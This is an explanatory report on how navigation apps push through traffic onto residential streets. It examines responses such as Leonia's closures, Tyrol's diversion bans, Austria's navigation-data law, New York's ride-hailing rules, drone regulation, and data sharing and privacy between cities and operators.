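Leonia is a small borough near the George Washington Bridge, which carries traffic into Manhattan. When the highways to the bridge back up, navigation apps offer drivers a route through the borough's narrow, hilly streets. Some residents could not get out of their driveways in the morning, according to *Flooded With Navigation App Users, a Town Closes Its Streets* (Rojc, 2018). In January 2018, Leonia closed 60 streets during the morning and afternoon rush to everyone except residents and people who worked in the borough. Other drivers risked a $200 fine. The closure removed most of the town from the routes that navigation apps offered at those hours.

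A lawyer from a nearby town sued, and in August 2018 a New Jersey judge struck down the closure because Leonia had not obtained approval from the state's transportation department. The judge did not decide whether a town may favor its own residents.

The closure had also upset local shopkeepers, who said it kept customers away. A rule that admits anyone with a destination in town would have addressed that complaint and still stopped the commuters.

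Any relief in Leonia may also have come at the expense of neighboring towns, since the commuters still had to reach the bridge.

### How a closure moves cars to the next street

Suppose the highway example, with its 4,000 cars an hour, also has a second residential street. This street takes 22 minutes when empty, two more than the first, and slows at the same rate as the other roads.

| | Highway | First street | Second street | Trip time |
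|---|---|---|---|---|
| No limit | 2,800 | 800 | 400 | 24 minutes |
| First street capped at 400 cars | 3,000 | 400 | 600 | 25 minutes (22 on the first street) |
| First street closed | 3,200 | 0 | 800 | 26 minutes |
| Both streets closed | 4,000 | 0 | 0 | 30 minutes |

Closing the first street displaces 800 cars. Half return to the highway and half move to the second street, where traffic doubles. The two streets together have a third fewer cars than before, so the closure does some good. But a city that counted cars only on the first street would report complete success, and people on the second street would ask the city to close theirs too.

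The displaced cars split evenly because both remaining roads slow down at the same rate. If the second street were so narrow that every 50 cars added a minute, it would take only a fifth of the displaced cars.

If the first street is capped at 400 cars, it takes 22 minutes while the other roads take 25, so more drivers want to use it than the cap allows. The city then has to choose who gets in, whether by residence, lottery or order of arrival.

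### Tyrol's bans on diversion traffic

Tyrol, an Austrian state on the main route between Germany and Italy, has closed roads on a much larger scale. Since 2019 it has banned drivers from leaving congested main routes to take local roads, as *Tyrol closes local roads to drivers avoiding traffic jams* (2026) explains. Residents, deliveries and guests arriving at or leaving a place along the road are exempt. The exemptions therefore depend on where a trip begins or ends, whereas Leonia's rule depended on where the driver lived or worked.

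In 2026, the summer bans ran from May 1 to November 1, on Saturdays, Sundays and public holidays from 7 a.m. to 7 p.m. The district of Reutte added May 29 and October 2 (the day before a German national holiday), according to Land Tirol's *Verkehrsbeschränkende Maßnahmen an starken Reisetagen im Bezirk Reutte*. That brought the district's total to 61 days. Police and officers appointed by the state send drivers back to the main road, and traffic lights in some places control how many cars pass. The officers presumably rely on what drivers say about their destination.

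Noise is not the only reason for the bans. In the village of Ellbögen, traffic blocked the roads so completely after an accident that the ambulance service had to call a helicopter, a member of parliament from Tyrol said in the debate on Nationalrat's *Bericht des Ausschusses für Verkehr und Mobilität über die Regierungsvorlage (410 d.B.)* (2026). Daniel Schmid, who represents Tyrol in Austria's upper house, said in a speech recorded by the Bundesrat (2026) that when the road between Nassereith and Obsteig was closed, navigation devices sent drivers along a municipal road too narrow in places for two vehicles to pass each other.

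### What the number of turned-back cars measures

Schmid said Tyrol has about 40 bans and had turned back more than 1.1 million vehicles in just over a year. If the bans applied on about 100 days in that period, officers turned back about 11,000 vehicles a day, or around 275 at each ban. Over 12 hours, that is about 23 an hour. Without a ban, those vehicles would more than double the traffic on a village street that normally carries 20 cars an hour. The real numbers must vary a lot between places and weekends.

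The number of vehicles turned back has grown quickly. The South Tyrolean news site stol.it reported about 27,000 in the first summer and later, citing the Tyrolean government, about 250,000 in a single winter across the whole state. In the winter before June 2026, Reutte and Imst alone turned back 183,200, according to Land Tirol (2026). More drivers may be trying to leave the main roads, but Tyrol has also added bans, and more checkpoints catch more cars.

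The number of cars turned back is a count of failed attempts to use local roads. It leaves out drivers who got through and drivers who stayed on the motorway because they had heard of the ban, and it may include the same car twice if its driver tried two exits. If everyone knew about the ban and obeyed it, officers would turn back nobody. In the first year, officials noted that officers turned back fewer vehicles in September than in June and attributed the drop to better-informed drivers. But June also had two long holiday weekends, when more tourists were on the road.

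Traffic counters would give a better answer. Tyrol has about 170 permanent ones on its provincial roads, according to Land Tirol, but the published yearly averages are too coarse. If a ban removed 1,000 cars a day from a road that averages 4,000, and applied on 61 days, the yearly average would fall by about 167 cars a day, or 4%. Traffic on the old road beside the Brenner motorway grew by about 3% between 2023 and 2024, Land Tirol reports, and growth like that would hide most of the effect. Traffic on that road also varies widely from day to day. At Brennersee, near the Italian border, it carried 3,340 vehicles on an average day in 2024 and about 7,970 on the busiest day, a Sunday.

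A fair test would compare Saturdays and Sundays with and without a ban, both on the same road and on the roads around it. Tyrol's transport officials expect some displacement and warn that a new measure can create new diversion routes, which then need further bans. In 2026 the state extended the summer bans in the Kufstein district to more roads around Ebbs and Walchsee. The extension fits the pattern of the second street in the example, though the transport councillor attributed it to worsening traffic on busy days.

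In August 2025, the Bavarian district of Rosenheim also banned diversion traffic at ten motorway exits on the routes toward Salzburg and Kufstein, and other German districts followed.

### What Austria now requires of navigation services

A ban works badly if the driver's navigation app doesn't include it. Tourists follow the app off the motorway, meet a police officer and have to turn around. Fremont had the same problem when Google took more than three months to add a turn ban to its map. Tyrol's parliament asked the federal government for a solution in 2018, according to a speaker in the national debate.

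Austria has responded with an amendment to its law on intelligent transport systems, the IVS-Gesetz. The lower house passed it unanimously on March 25, 2026, and the upper house, the Bundesrat, raised no objection on April 10. Paragraph 10(2) of the ministry's draft, Parlament Österreich's *Bundesgesetz, mit dem das IVS-Gesetz geändert wird*, requires service providers to include certain official data in their services without delay once an authority has published the data in machine-readable form on a national portal. The government's notes on the final bill, Parlament Österreich's *Erläuterungen*, list the data as traffic plans, traffic rules, restrictions and temporary traffic management measures.

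The amendment took effect on April 24, 2026, a week before the summer bans began. A company that breaks the rule faces a fine of up to 6,000 euros, according to JUSLINE's *§ 17 IVS-G Strafbestimmung* (2026). The duty comes from a 2022 EU regulation that already applied directly in Austria, so the amendment mainly adds the penalty. A 6,000-euro fine is trivial for a company the size of Google. The fine would matter more if authorities could impose it separately for each ban missing from the company's map, since 40 missing bans would then cost up to 240,000 euros.

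Politicians described the effect more strongly than the draft does. Schmid said navigation devices must not show a legally forbidden route as an alternative. The draft only requires services to "include" the data. The provider of an app that showed a warning about the ban but still offered the route might argue that it had complied. Lawmakers clearly wanted route planning to account for the bans, and a court could read the sentence that way.

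The exemptions make this harder for the software. Under Tyrol's bans, a family may use a road to reach a hotel in the village but not to pass through on the way to Italy. If an app removed the road from its map, as it would for an ordinary closure, the hotel's guests would get no directions. The app therefore needs data on which road segments belong to each restricted area, and must allow them only for trips that start or end there.

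The rule also depends on authorities publishing their restrictions. According to the government's notes, Austria will use an EU option that, in the centers of major cities, requires publication only for roads with more than 7,000 vehicles a day. Few residential streets are that busy. A city can still publish a ban on a small street, but it doesn't have to.

From 2013, an earlier version of the law let the minister require services that used the state's digital road map to recommend routes only on an official network for through traffic, according to JUSLINE (2013). That would have kept through traffic off every other road without a separate ban for each one, but a company with its own map could have avoided the requirement. The 2026 draft drops this explicit power and extends the new duty to companies that use their own maps.

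Neither approach replaces enforcement on the road, because drivers who know the local roads don't need an app to find them. Elisabeth Götze, a Green member of parliament, supported the amendment but called for many more checks at motorway exits. If checkpoints with unchanged staff and hours turn back fewer drivers, the updated maps are probably working, especially if traffic counts in the villages also fall.

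### France's decree on secondary roads

France tried to influence which routes navigation apps suggest while leaving the roads open to everyone. A decree of August 2022 reportedly aims to "avoid encouraging massive use of secondary roads for through traffic".

The group's 2023 article, *Automated navigation systems are still wreaking havoc on small towns' streets*, explains how the decree is supposed to work. Local authorities mark sections of secondary road that should not serve as relief routes in a national map database that any navigation company can consult. Drivers can still legally use these roads, so apps following the decree would have to leave out legal routes, which Waze's volunteers said they generally don't do.

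In 2023 it was still unknown whether the apps had changed. Apple, Google and Waze did not comment to AlgorithmWatch, and the manager of the database project described what it would do in the future. In Trémuson, a town of fewer than 2,200 people beside a busy expressway, the mayor said that apps still sent cars and heavy trucks through the center as soon as the expressway slowed. The town had tried traffic-calming measures and contacted some of the companies, without success. One town's experience can't show that the decree failed, particularly if authorities had not yet marked the roads.

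Researchers could test whether the apps use the database by requesting routes past 100 marked sections and 100 similar unmarked ones during traffic jams, before and after the marking. If the apps used it, they would suggest the marked sections less often than before, and the unmarked ones about as often or slightly more.

### Public roads closed to outsiders

Traffic engineers and officials elsewhere feared that Leonia's plan would lead towns to bar outsiders from public roads whenever they liked. Taxpayers outside a town often help pay for its roads, and its residents drive through other towns too. If ten towns along a highway all closed their streets to outsiders, each would have quieter streets, but its commuters would lose the shortcuts through the other nine.

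A rule based on residence also treats equally harmful trips differently. A Leonia resident who takes a side street to the bridge makes as much noise as a commuter from the next town, and has a faster trip once the commuters are gone. US law allows some favoritism of this kind. In 1977 the Supreme Court upheld a county's rule that reserved parking on certain streets for residents, partly because it reduced noise and traffic. Closing a street to nonresidents goes further than restricting parking, since a driver who can't park there can still drive through.

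Tyrol's rule is easier to defend because drivers passing through a village can use the motorway instead, even if it is slow, while visitors to the village need its roads. The rule also treats locals and tourists who are only passing through the same, at least if officers apply it evenly. But it still puts the burden of a traffic jam on the people already stuck in it.

### New York's cap on ride-hailing licences

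The number of for-hire vehicles in New York grew from about 63,000 in 2015 to more than 100,000 in 2018. That August, the city stopped issuing most new licences for them, except for wheelchair-accessible cars. It later made exceptions for electric cars. Uber challenged the cap in court and lost.

A licence cap limits the number of cars but not how long each one is driven. If the drivers of 1,000 cars go from eight hours a day to ten, time on the road rises by 25% with no new licences. The cap can still reduce empty driving, because a fixed number of cars will be busier as demand grows. It also makes existing licences scarce, which benefits owners who rent their cars to drivers.

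In 2019 New York City tried to limit empty driving directly. Ride-hailing cars spent about 41% of their time in the busiest part of Manhattan without passengers, and the city ordered the companies to cut this to 31% at peak hours. The fleet could then have provided the same passenger hours with about 14% less time on the road. The companies could also have met the target by making empty cars wait just outside the area, which would have moved the harm to other streets. Uber sued, and in December a state judge struck the rule down as arbitrary before it had its full effect.

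The city's minimum pay rule for drivers created a similar incentive. In 2019 it set the minimum for a ride at

(0.631 × miles + 0.287 × minutes)/0.58 dollars,

where 0.58 is the share of time that drivers had a passenger. A ride of 7.5 miles and 30 minutes had to pay $23.00. If drivers were busy 65% of the time and the city updated the formula, the same ride would have to pay $20.53. Lyft and then Uber began to stop some drivers from logging in when demand was low. This reduces empty time in the company's records, but a driver who is locked out may still be sitting in a car nearby.

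The effect of the licence cap on congestion is hard to isolate. The pay rule and a state surcharge on rides in Manhattan both began in February 2019, six months after the cap, and the pandemic sharply reduced traffic a year later. A simple comparison of traffic before and after August 2018 would mix the effects of all four.

### Who can limit drone flights in the United States

A city has much less power over the air than over its streets. Federal law gives the national government control of the airspace, and the FAA decides how aircraft may use it. In 1973 the Supreme Court struck down a curfew that Burbank, California, had imposed on jets taking off at night, because federal law preempted it. In 2017 a federal court threw out drone rules in Newton, Massachusetts, including one that banned low flights over private land without the owner's permission.

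Cities control land use, and the FAA accepts that they can generally decide where drones may take off and land, as long as they don't use this power to manage the airspace. A city can therefore refuse a depot in a residential area or require a distance from homes. Limits on flight hours or paths are riskier, even as conditions of a land-use permit, because they resemble the curfew in Burbank. A city has more leverage before it approves a depot. Afterward it can do little but ask, as Richardson did when it sought shorter hours and other routes. A city that owns the site may also be able to set terms as a landlord.

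The FAA's general rule for small drones requires the pilot to keep the aircraft in sight, which rules out most deliveries. Companies such as Amazon and Zipline have flown farther by obtaining airline-style certificates and exemptions one at a time. In August 2025 the agency proposed a standing rule, Part 108, for flights beyond the pilot's sight. Delivery companies could get a permit for up to 100 active drones, or a certificate with closer supervision for larger fleets. Operators would tell the FAA where they planned to fly and roughly how many flights they expected each day.

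A cap of 100 drones would not guarantee quiet. If each made ten deliveries a day, the fleet would make 1,000, as many as the FAA allows at Amazon's depot in Richardson. Counting flights out and back, three equally busy paths would each carry about 667 passes a day over the homes below. A limit of 50 passes a day over each home would prevent this concentration. To make all 1,000 deliveries, the company would then need 40 separate paths or a second depot. The FAA could put such a limit in its approval, but a city probably could not impose one.

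### When a cap works better than a charge

In 1974 the economist Martin Weitzman worked out when a regulator that is unsure about costs should set a price rather than a quantity. The choice depends largely on how sharply the harm rises, and the highway example, with its single residential street, shows why.

Suppose the number of cars varies from day to day, and the city has to choose one rule in advance. It can charge $1.50 to use the residential street, a toll that drivers treat like five extra minutes of travel, or it can cap the street at 500 cars an hour.

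| Total cars an hour | On the street with the toll | On the street with the cap | Best number if every car does 20 minutes of harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3,000 | 0 | 500 | 0 |
| 4,000 | 500 | 500 | 500 |
| 5,000 | 1,000 | 500 | 1,000 |

If every car harms residents by the same amount, worth 20 minutes of a driver's time, the toll gives the best result on all three days. On the busiest day, the highway is so slow that more cars should use the street despite the harm. The cap keeps them out, which leaves drivers and residents together worse off by the equivalent of 2,500 minutes of driver time every hour.

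Now suppose traffic on the street flows well with up to 500 cars but jams above that, blocking ambulances. The toll lets in 1,000 cars on the busiest day, when the highway is also at its worst. A $3 toll would hold traffic to 500 that day but keep every car off the street on an ordinary day, when 500 could use it safely. The cap allows 500 cars on each of the three days.

Ellbögen's blocked road resembles the second case, which supports Tyrol's use of bans on peak travel days. Traffic noise on an already busy road is closer to the first case, because another 100 cars barely change the sound level. A city could also combine tolls and bans, charging a modest toll on ordinary days and closing the street whenever traffic counters show that it is close to jamming.

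## Sharing data between operators and cities

Many of the charges and limits in the last two sections depend on cities and operators sharing data. A navigation app can't route around a turn ban that is missing from its map, and a city can't set a sensible toll without knowing how many cars use the street. Cities and operators share data in three main ways.

| Arrangement | What they share | What it can change |
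|---|---|---|
| The city informs operators | Closures, turn bans, speed limits | The map that the routing software searches |
| Operators inform the city | Trips, speeds, vehicle positions | What the city knows when it writes its rules |
| Joint control | Requests to avoid a road, and reports on how many drivers did | The routes that apps recommend |

When a city tells apps about a road closure, they can reroute all the cars that follow the same routing policy within minutes. But the software still picks the fastest route among the roads that remain open, so it may send all of those cars down the next street. If the city and the operators control routing jointly, they can prevent this by agreeing on where the diverted cars should go.

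### Waze and its public partners

Waze runs a free data exchange with public agencies. The program began with ten cities in October 2014, according to a Waze fact sheet, and its website now mentions about 3,000 partners. The agencies report crashes, construction and road closures. In return, they get anonymous data on incidents and slowdowns, including a hazard feed that Waze updates every two minutes, and more than a year of past traffic data.

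When a partner closes a road on Waze's map, Waze stops sending traffic through it. Google was slow to add one of Fremont's turn bans, which shows how much the speed of updates matters.

The data that cities receive is less useful for protecting residents. If 500 cars an hour drive down a street at a steady 25 mph, a feed of hazards and slowdowns won't show a slowdown there, though the traffic may still bother residents. Waze could count its own users on that street because, as the National Academies' *Data Integration, Sharing, and Management for Transportation Planning and Traffic Operations* (2025) explains, everyone who uses the app shares their GPS location as they drive. But the feed doesn't include that count.

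Residents can't check the data Waze shares with cities. Cities that join its data-sharing partnership must agree never to make the data public, according to Route Fifty's *How Waze partners with cities on data sharing* (2018).

### What EU law requires

The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU)* 2022/670, most of which has applied since January 2025, requires some of this data sharing. Each country must have a national access point, a single portal for road data. Navigation services must "process and include", at no extra cost to users, the traffic rules, temporary traffic measures and traffic circulation plans that authorities publish there.

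A circulation plan is a permanent scheme for guiding traffic around a recurring problem. A city could presumably use one to favor the main road at rush hour while the side street stays legally open, which would go further than a list of closures. However, neither the regulation nor the Austrian amendment that added a fine for breaking this duty explicitly requires an app to rank its routes according to the plan.

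The regulation also doesn't require a town to draw up a plan or digitize a paper one, so a village without the staff to do this gets little protection.

Authorities can also ask companies for data. The list in the regulation's annex, reproduced by the legal database Lexaris, includes traffic volumes, speeds, queues and travel times. Companies can charge a fair price, and the wording seems to leave them room to refuse. Until the end of 2027, the rules on these types of data cover only motorways and other major roads. The list doesn't include routes or recommendations, so even after that, a city could learn that a residential street carries 700 cars an hour but not how many of them an app had sent.

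Each country must check that companies comply. It can ask them for a declaration backed by evidence, and must check a random sample of the declarations it receives.

### The SOCRATES 2.0 trials

SOCRATES2.0, a project partly funded by the EU, tested closer cooperation in Amsterdam, Antwerp, Copenhagen and Munich. Its partners included road authorities, BMW and the navigation companies TomTom and Be-Mobile. The project's website reports 9,000 participants, while ERTICO, a European partnership for transport technology, reports more than 20,000. Chris de Veer of the province of North Holland said his province joined because drivers now depend on their apps, so road signs no longer give it much influence over traffic (SOCRATES2.0, 2021).

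Huisken, Pepikj and colleagues (2020), in *Optimising Network Traffic Flow with Cooperative Traffic Management in the Amsterdam Region*, describe how joint control worked there:

1. A central system combined data from road sensors and vehicles into one picture of 118 main stretches of road, with forecasts for the next 15 minutes.
2. When it detected or expected a problem, it asked the navigation companies either to keep drivers off a stretch or to send them along a particular route.
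3. Be-Mobile's app, Flitsmeister, found users whose routes crossed a stretch to avoid, and offered them the fastest alternative if it added less than 15 minutes.
4. Each driver accepted or refused, and an independent assessor collected the results.

Apps usually divert drivers only after a jam has formed, so acting on a forecast could prevent some jams. But a request to avoid a road can concentrate traffic on another one, since drivers making the same trip would all get the same alternative. If that alternative included a small street outside the 118 stretches, the central system would have no data on the extra cars there.

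The pandemic changed traffic shortly after the Amsterdam trial began in December 2019. When Huisken and colleagues presented their paper in November 2020, they had too little data to tell whether traffic had improved.

In Antwerp, the trial concerned two tunnels under the river Scheldt. The Kennedy tunnel carries 160,000 vehicles a day and the Liefkenshoek tunnel, which charges a toll, only 40,000, according to Cities Today's *Liefkenshoek Tunnel, Antwerp*. When the road authority activated the scheme, apps offered drivers bound for the Kennedy tunnel a voucher for a free trip through the other one. Be-Mobile reports its results in SOCRATES2.0's *Be-Mobile's End User Services in the SOCRATES 2.0 Project*. Of the drivers it targeted, 78% got an offer, 88% of those accepted, and 69% of those who accepted then avoided the Kennedy tunnel:

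0.78 × 0.88 × 0.69 = 0.47.

About 47% of the targeted drivers avoided the tunnel. That figure includes any who would have avoided it without a voucher, so the scheme's effect was probably smaller. Be-Mobile hopes that road authorities will pay it for results like these, which gives it a reason to present them favorably.

The effect on traffic depends on how many drivers the app reaches. If it reached 5% of Kennedy tunnel traffic all day and diverted 47% of those drivers, about 3,800 vehicles would switch to the Liefkenshoek tunnel, reducing traffic in the Kennedy tunnel by 2.4% and increasing it in the Liefkenshoek tunnel by 9.4%. In an earlier Amsterdam trial with about 20,000 participants, half of the drivers followed the advice they got on the road, but they were too small a share of traffic for any effect to be measurable, according to *Evaluation results of the Amsterdam, Netherlands,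 practical trial*.

*BMW's End User Services in the SOCRATES 2.0 Project* (SOCRATES2.0, 2021) reports that participants followed BMW's advice mostly because they trusted it and wanted to avoid congestion and save time. The voucher and the wish to balance traffic ranked clearly lower, so money may not have been the main reason drivers cooperated. Be-Mobile also found that fewer drivers followed through when the Liefkenshoek route was slower, though a considerable share still did. Requests to keep off a quiet street will often mean a slower trip, so drivers will probably comply with them at lower rates.

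The companies also kept control of the routes. For events at Amsterdam's football stadium, the traffic center could suggest a parking garage and a route to it. Be-Mobile used only the garage suggestion and calculated the fastest route itself. BMW argues that authorities should describe the problem and leave the routing to companies, although in Munich it guided visitors to the trade fair along streets the authorities had chosen. Serge van Dam of the Dutch national road authority concluded that publishing data in a standard format doesn't mean that apps will use it.

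The Copenhagen trial came closest to accounting for people outside the cars. It aimed to steer drivers away from busy cycling spots and polluted places, according to Technolution's *SOCRATES2.0 introduces network-wide traffic management to Europe*.

### Trip records in New York and California

New York can demand data from ride-hailing companies because it licenses them. Since 2019, the large companies have had to report when a passenger requested each ride, when and in which zone it started and ended, how far the car drove, and what the driver earned. The city publishes most of this data. It used figures from records like these for its minimum pay rule and its attempt to limit empty driving in Manhattan.

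The state of California regulates Uber and Lyft through its Public Utilities Commission, which collected trip data for years but treated it as confidential. The commission only stopped presuming that the companies' annual reports should be secret in 2020. San Francisco's transportation authority therefore had to rely on car positions that researchers had scraped from the apps. Scraping works only while the apps show those positions, and it missed the drive to each passenger. New York's records include the times of both the request and the pickup, and most of the time between them is probably the driver's trip to the passenger.

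Neither source shows which streets a car used. A published record of a 12-minute ride between two New York zones looks the same whether the driver took an avenue or residential streets. The records can show how much ride-hailing there is and how busy the cars are, but not whether a routing rule concentrated traffic on particular streets.

### The Mobility Data Specification

In 2018 the Los Angeles transportation department created the Mobility Data Specification (MDS), a common format for exchanging data with companies that rent out scooters and bicycles. Companies use it to report where each vehicle is and the path of each trip. The city uses it to send them rules, such as areas where riders can't park. A later version also covers taxis, ride-hailing cars and delivery robots.

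The city could insist on data sharing because the companies needed its permit. In 2019 it suspended the permit of Jump, then owned by Uber, for refusing to share live data. California cities can't withhold permits from robotaxi companies, because the state issues them.

MDS data doesn't include riders' names, but a trip repeated every morning from a house to an office can reveal who made it. In 2013, Yves-Alexandre de Montjoye and colleagues found that four approximate places and times were enough to single out 95% of the 1.5 million people in a set of phone location data. In 2014, New York released records of about 173 million taxi trips, with codes hiding the taxis' numbers. A software developer soon reversed the codes, and others matched photographs of celebrities getting into taxis to particular trips.

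Justin Sanchez, a scooter rider, sued Los Angeles in 2020 with the help of the American Civil Liberties Union and the Electronic Frontier Foundation. He argued that collecting precise trip data without a warrant was an unreasonable search under the US Constitution. A federal appeals court rejected the claim in 2022, reasoning that riders knowingly give their location to the scooter company and so can't reasonably expect it to stay private. The ruling made the program legal, but it didn't show that the city needs such detailed data.

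### Counting cars without following people

A city can study traffic on a street using totals instead of records of individual trips. For example, an operator could report how many of its vehicles used each road segment in each hour, leaving out any count below ten. It could also report how many of those vehicles neither started nor ended their trip in the neighborhood, which would measure cut-through traffic without showing the city anyone's journey.

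Totals can still reveal something about a person if someone compares two that differ by one trip. Operators can prevent this by adding random noise, using a method called *differential privacy*. At a commonly used setting, noise of about 1.4 cars hides whether any one trip is part of a count. But a trip that crosses 50 segments appears in 50 counts, and hiding all of it requires noise of about 71 cars in each. A count of 500 cars an hour is still useful with that much noise, but a count of 20 is not, even if averaging over 20 weekdays cuts the noise to about 16 cars. Averaging also weakens the protection for someone who makes the same trip on all 20 days.

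This method therefore works best on the streets with the worst concentration. It works less well for recording how quiet a street was before the traffic came, but a city can measure that with its own roadside counter.

### Flight paths

Cities receive very little comparable data about drones. Remote ID signals give each drone's position, altitude and speed about once a second, but no federal rule requires delivery companies to share their flight logs with cities. A city could install receivers on a few public buildings, much as one Richardson resident did at home, and count the flights within range.

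Drone companies have the data in a form they can share. Several that fly around Dallas exchange planned flight paths to avoid collisions. A city would still have to ask for these paths, and for the flight plans that operators would give the FAA under its proposed Part 108.

A city could ask a drone operator to agree to monthly reports before it approves a depot. This probably carries less legal risk than restricting flight paths, since reporting doesn't control the airspace. The reports could give the number of passes per hour and the lowest altitude for each 200-metre-wide square of the city. Leaving out the end of each flight would protect customers' addresses but also hide the hovering, which is the loudest part. Counting deliveries per square and deleting very small totals would be a better compromise.

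### Who has to act on the data

Sharing data about harm changes routes only if the city or the operator acts on it. If the city in the highway example only publishes the number of cars on the residential shortcut, travel times stay the same and so does the traffic. To change the routes, the city has to use the data to set a toll or a cap, or the operator has to add a penalty to its software.

Publicity can sometimes get a company to change its routes when no law requires it to. Waymo in Atlanta and Amazon in Richardson both changed some routes after residents complained. Both companies could fix the problem without making their customers wait much longer, and residents knew whose vehicles they were. Navigation apps are under less pressure, because a car that follows Google Maps looks like any other car.

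Even a city with the power to act needs more than traffic data. It couldn't work out what toll to set from a count of cars alone, even a perfect one. New York had detailed records, but a court still struck down its limit on empty driving.

### The minimum data for testing a routing policy

To test whether a shared policy caused the traffic on a street, a city would need at least the following.

| Data | Who has it | Why the city needs it |
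|---|---|---|
| Hourly vehicle counts on the street, the main road and parallel streets, before and after the change | City | To tell whether traffic grew, moved or became concentrated |
| Number of trips between the surrounding areas, by hour | Operators, travel surveys | To separate the policy's effect from growth in trips |
| Each operator's vehicles on the street, by hour, and how many were passing through | Operators | To separate an operator's traffic from local drivers and rival apps |
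| How often the software recommended the street, and how often drivers followed | Operators | To separate the software's advice from drivers' own choices |
| Dates of changes to the routing rule | Operators | To know which days to compare |
| Closures, crashes, roadworks and police enforcement | City | To rule out other causes |

Ride-hailing fleets should count cars with passengers separately from empty ones. Drone operators should report the number of passes over each square instead of vehicle counts, and the number of deliveries instead of trips.

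These records still don't show what would have happened under another rule. The operator could estimate this by rerunning the same day's trips under the other rule, using its own software and a traffic model that adjusts speeds as cars move. Suppose the model predicts 690 cars an hour on the street under the current rule and 310 under the other. If the city's counter shows 700, the model fits that street well, and the current rule probably accounts for about 380 of the cars. If the counter shows 450, the city shouldn't rely on either prediction.

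A switchback experiment would be a stronger test. The operator would alternate between the two routing rules on a schedule while the city's counters recorded traffic under both, so nobody would have to model the other rule. The operator would also share much less data, only the schedule and enough trip totals to check that demand stayed the same, with no individual routes.
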